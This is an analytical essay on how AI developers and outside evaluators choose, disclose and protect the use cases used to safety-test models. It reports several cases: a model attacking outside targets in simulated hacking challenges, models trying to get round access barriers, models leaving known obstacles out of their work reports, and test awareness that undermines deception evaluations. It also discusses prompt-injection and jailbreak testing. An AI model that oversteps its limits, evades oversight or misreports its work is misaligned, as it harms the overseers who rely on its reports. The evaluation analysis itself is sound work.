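Anthropic's biological tests show why the blocking result matters. Teams that included specialists in phages (viruses that infect bacteria) worked on research problems with Mythos 5.2, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, an outsider can't tell whether a score of 5 or an estimate of 30 days would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic's policy doesn't fix the deciding tests in advance, which leaves room for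 expert judgement but makes that judgement hard to check.

A reviewer can also compare the tests with the developer's advertising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the models for professional documents, coding and using a computer. The September card had already reported tests of Astra in messaging, email, project-management and sales software, on tasks designed to invite mistakes. With the default customer instructions, 3.0% of runs ended in an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised purchase. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promotes Fable for coding, finance and the sciences, so a reviewer should look for safety tests in finance and ask for a reason if there are none. A reviewer can also compare the tests with the developer's safety framework. Google's framework includes harmful manipulation, so Google would need to explain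 why if a Gemini card had no test of it.

### Who should choose

Developers are the obvious people to choose the use cases, because they hold the usage data and can fix the problems that tests find. But they also lose money when a test delays a release, and even a conscientious company will find it easier to test for problems it already knows how to fix.

External evaluators choose different use cases from the developer, and these can reveal behavior that the developer's own tests miss. Astra never attacked the forbidden target that OpenAI had planted near some very hard hacking problems, but it attacked outside targets in about 12% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges. OpenAI's result alone would therefore have been much too reassuring. The rate in the institute's challenges fell to 2 in 500 when it stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits.

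Outside evaluators are independent but have poor access to the models they test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days, with high-volume access to its reasoning for two of them. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. At the second-highest reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples expressed this awareness. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

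Regulators have the authority to demand better access, but they are too slow to keep a list of test scenarios current. OpenAI published four system cards or updates in the eleven weeks from 3 September to 17 November. A list that a regulator had approved for the first would have been out of date by the last. Raman and colleagues add that current rules focus more on acute dangers than on harms that build up across society, such as the combined effect of many slightly biased decisions.

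The work of choosing use cases is probably best divided. The developer would propose uses and publish its reasons, and outside evaluators would add others without needing its approval. The regulator would set the minimum access and time those evaluators get. This leaves the detailed choice with people who can update it, while making it harder for a developer to quietly leave out an awkward use.

### Disclosure duties and third-party assurance

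Outsiders need to know who uses a model to judge whether the tested uses match the real ones. In their 2025 proposal, Raman and colleagues divide the duty to supply this information between "providers", who make a model available to others, and deployers. Providers would disclose whom they serve, or at least enough for outside researchers to study it. They would also fund research into how development decisions, such as the choice of training data, affect fairness later. Deployers would disclose information about their users and how the product adapts to each of them, and would test for unfairness in the model's output, in the decisions people make with it, and in society as a whole.

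The proposal sets duties to gather information because nobody can specify a fair outcome for a model with no fixed use. A rule that one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of another's makes sense for hiring software but can't be applied to a chatbot that explains recipes. Both parties have to take part because each knows things the other may not. In speech recognition, for example, a provider can discover that its model makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but only someone closer to the product will know that a court uses the transcripts as its official record.

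A provider could meet much of the need by publishing totals for each sector, such as the number of health products built on its model, instead of a customer list, which companies will say is a trade secret. Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability, can expose sensitive information and could overburden small firms, so they want the duties to depend on a company's resources. Their argument for collecting the information is convincing, but they haven't tested whether anyone would use it.

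Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a procedure for outsiders who do have access. They borrow the idea of *assurance* from accounting. In their usage, an audit examines the results, usually after deployment, while assurance also examines how people produced those results and can begin during development. The assessor works with four documents:

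1. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from the first proposal to monitoring.
2. An interview protocol has questions for each group, including managers, developers, end users and people affected by the system.
3. A maturity matrix compares the work at each stage with good practice.
4. A report template includes recommendations for improvement.

The interviews are the most useful part for reviewing a choice of use cases because they can reveal gaps in the developer's written list. A call-centre worker, for example, may tell the assessor about customer needs that the list omits.

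The team tried the procedure on two real systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. It also interviewed six experts. In the trials, the team found problems specific to each system and concluded that the procedure was usable in both organisations, though it needed flexibility and good timing. This evidence is encouraging but early, because the researchers carried out both trials themselves and don't claim to show that a better process causes better results. Both systems also had a known purpose, so the trials don't show whether an assessor could judge a list of uses for a model without one. For now, the procedure suits the pharmacy chain, which knows what it will use the model for, better than the company that supplies the model.

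### Training to the test

A drawback of publishing the tested uses is that developers can then train their models to do well on them. This is harmless, even welcome, if the model gets better at the whole use. If a developer sees "combining medicines" on the list and improves every answer about medicines, parents benefit. It is a problem if the model learns the particular test questions, or if the developer neglects every use that isn't on the list.

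Astra's results on prompt injection may include a mild case. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red to test it. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested it with 1,810 attacks of its own:

| Test | Before | Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attacks: share that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% | About 18 times |
| Gray Swan's attacks: chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% | About 3 times |

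The rows use different measures, but converting Gray Swan's figures to a rate per attempt gives only about a 3.5-fold reduction. Astra improved on both tests, so it learned something general. It improved far more against the kind of attacker it had trained with, although this may be because Gray Swan's attacks are harder to defend against.

*Held-back scenarios* are tests that the evaluator keeps secret from the people who train the model. Suppose an evaluator writes 400 scenarios about medicines, publishes 200 chosen at random and hides the rest. The next model passes 98% of the published scenarios and 83% of the hidden ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than six points, so a 15-point gap is good evidence that the model learned the published scenarios. The 83% is therefore the more reliable figure.

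Developers already hold back material in several ways. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. After training had finished, it also wrote two of its tests of whether a model obeys restrictions. On one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a warning or access barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a biology test in which a model predicts the results of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet made public. The model can't have read the answers, but 21 questions are too few to detect anything except a large change.

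Keeping test scenarios hidden works only for a while. Once Astra's developers have seen its mistakes on a new test, they can train the next model to avoid them, and an outsider who runs a hidden scenario through a developer's API gives the developer a copy. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new scenarios and an agreement that the developer won't train on the old ones. Outsiders also can't check a hidden scenario for errors, so evaluators should publish each batch when they retire it.

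It makes sense to publish the use cases, weights and exclusions but keep the wording of the scenarios secret. A reviewer could also keep a few whole use cases secret until after the test. If a model does well on 12 announced uses and badly on 3 unannounced ones, the developer has probably prepared the model for the announced uses.

### Signs of a bad choice

**The tested uses haven't changed since the last model.** Developers need to repeat some tests to compare one model with the next, but a new model can do new things, and its users change too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, keep most of the everyday headings from September's original Astra card, including teenagers, images, health and errors that users had reported. Both add a test called MentalHealthBench, and the Sol and Luna update also adds a deception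 test called Blocker Deception. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A developer that had only repeated September's tests might have missed this.

A new product can make an existing list of use cases inadequate even if the model stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A reviewer should ask which tests cover an agent that works for weeks without supervision.

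If the developer gives no reasons for excluding certain uses, the reviewer should ask for them before judging the choice, because they may just not have been written down. If the planner can't give a reason, or the same reason would also exclude several uses that the developer did test, the list probably reflects habit or convenience.

**Serious incidents happen in untested uses.** OpenAI wrote its planted-target test only after the break-in at Hugging Face. One such surprise is forgivable in a new field. A second incident in a use that the first exposed is much harder to excuse, as is an incident in a use that the developer had seen go wrong but still hadn't tested, such as agents communicating with one another in Codex.
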